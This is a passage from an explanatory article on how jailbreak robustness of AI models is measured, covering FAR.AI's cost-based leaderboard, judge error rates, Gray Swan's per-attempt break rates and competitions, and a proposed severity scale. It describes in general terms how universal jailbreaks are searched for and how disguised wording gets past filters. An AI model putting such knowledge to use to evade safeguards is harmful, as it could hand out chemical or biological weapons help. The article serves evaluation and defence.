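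The figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit. Finding no successes among 1,000 random candidates is compatible with a true rate of up to three or four in 1,000, and this limit also depends on how many candidates the researchers tried. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak could mean that none exists or that they stopped too soon.

The dollar figures for the weaker models are probably too high for an experienced attacker. The tester's candidates worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so an experienced attacker would need one or two tries on average. The figures are probably too low for an attacker without FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare models, not as actual prices.

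FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 bought an attack on Grok that extracted harmful information in every field. In the technical report, however, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and none of the tester's 500 candidates was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

Even that zero is weak evidence that Grok was safe in biology. An answer counted as harmful help only if three automated judges agreed. In a check against 600 human labels, they counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would be credited with about 55 successes, just above the 54 it needed. In biology the judges missed 33%, so the same jailbreak would be credited with about 48 and fall short. Ten of the tester's candidates did reach the bar for biology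 on the earlier Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread evenly over all jailbreaks, but the counts are probably still too low.

Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to layered defenses that Anthropic and OpenAI have improved for more than a year. This explanation is plausible, but the test treats each service as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a filter or the model stopped a given attack. The researchers recommend input and output filters only as one layer among several, because disguised or indirect wording often gets past these filters.

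The test includes no harmless requests, so it can't detect excessive refusals. It also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would be expensive. The CISPA result suggests this omission could matter a great deal. Claude and GPT resisted a fixed set of attacks, which is easier than resisting a persistent attacker.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

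Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports a probability instead of a price. Part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds within one attempt. The tracker had results for 54 models on each of these two tests in early December 2026. The three newest were:

| Model | Report date | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
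| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. With a 5.7% chance per attempt, the attacker would reach about even odds in 12. Overlap between attempts would slow the attacker down, as it did in the study by Bassani and Sanchez.

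The success rate per attempt and FAR.AI's price measure can rank the same two models differently. One model might resist 999 out of 1,000 jailbreaks but answer any request made with the remaining one. Its break rate is only 0.1%, but whoever finds that jailbreak can reuse it. Another model might fail on 5% of attempts at random. It does well by FAR.AI's measure because it has no universal jailbreak, but an attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

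Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, the problem Young suspected with Qwen3Guard. This means outsiders can't check the items or their labels, whereas they can with JailbreakBench or HarmBench. The items are also hard to keep completely secret, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the prompts to its developer's servers.

The company finds new attacks through public competitions, where people can adapt to a model's replies. In the competition held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each message counted as one attempt, so these rates may not be comparable with the ones in the table.

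Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% therefore describes neither the typical participant, who broke none, nor the skilled minority, who would be the greater worry in practice.

The effort needed to break a system can also be measured in time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk given in December 2025, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Measuring time accounts for a skilled person's work, which FAR.AI's price for random search leaves out, but the result depends on who does the testing.

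### Grading jailbreaks by severity

All these units measure how hard a jailbreak is to find or how often one works, but they are little help in judging how much damage it could do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a system for rating that potential damage. It would grade a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws.

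A shared scale could help a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but only if the company hears about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find. Gleave heads FAR.AI, whose staff look for jailbreaks and so have a direct interest in better reporting.

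FAR.AI's test already covers part of what the Forum wants to grade. Its 75% rule measures a jailbreak's scope within a field, and the number of fields in which the jailbreak works extends that measure. A jailbreak that took months to find may take seconds to copy, so the effort needed to find one doesn't show how easy it is to deploy.

The capability gained is the hardest to measure. FAR.AI's judges check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct. They would therefore count a jailbreak that produced detailed but useless instructions as a full success, while a severity scale should give it a low grade. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, although Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.
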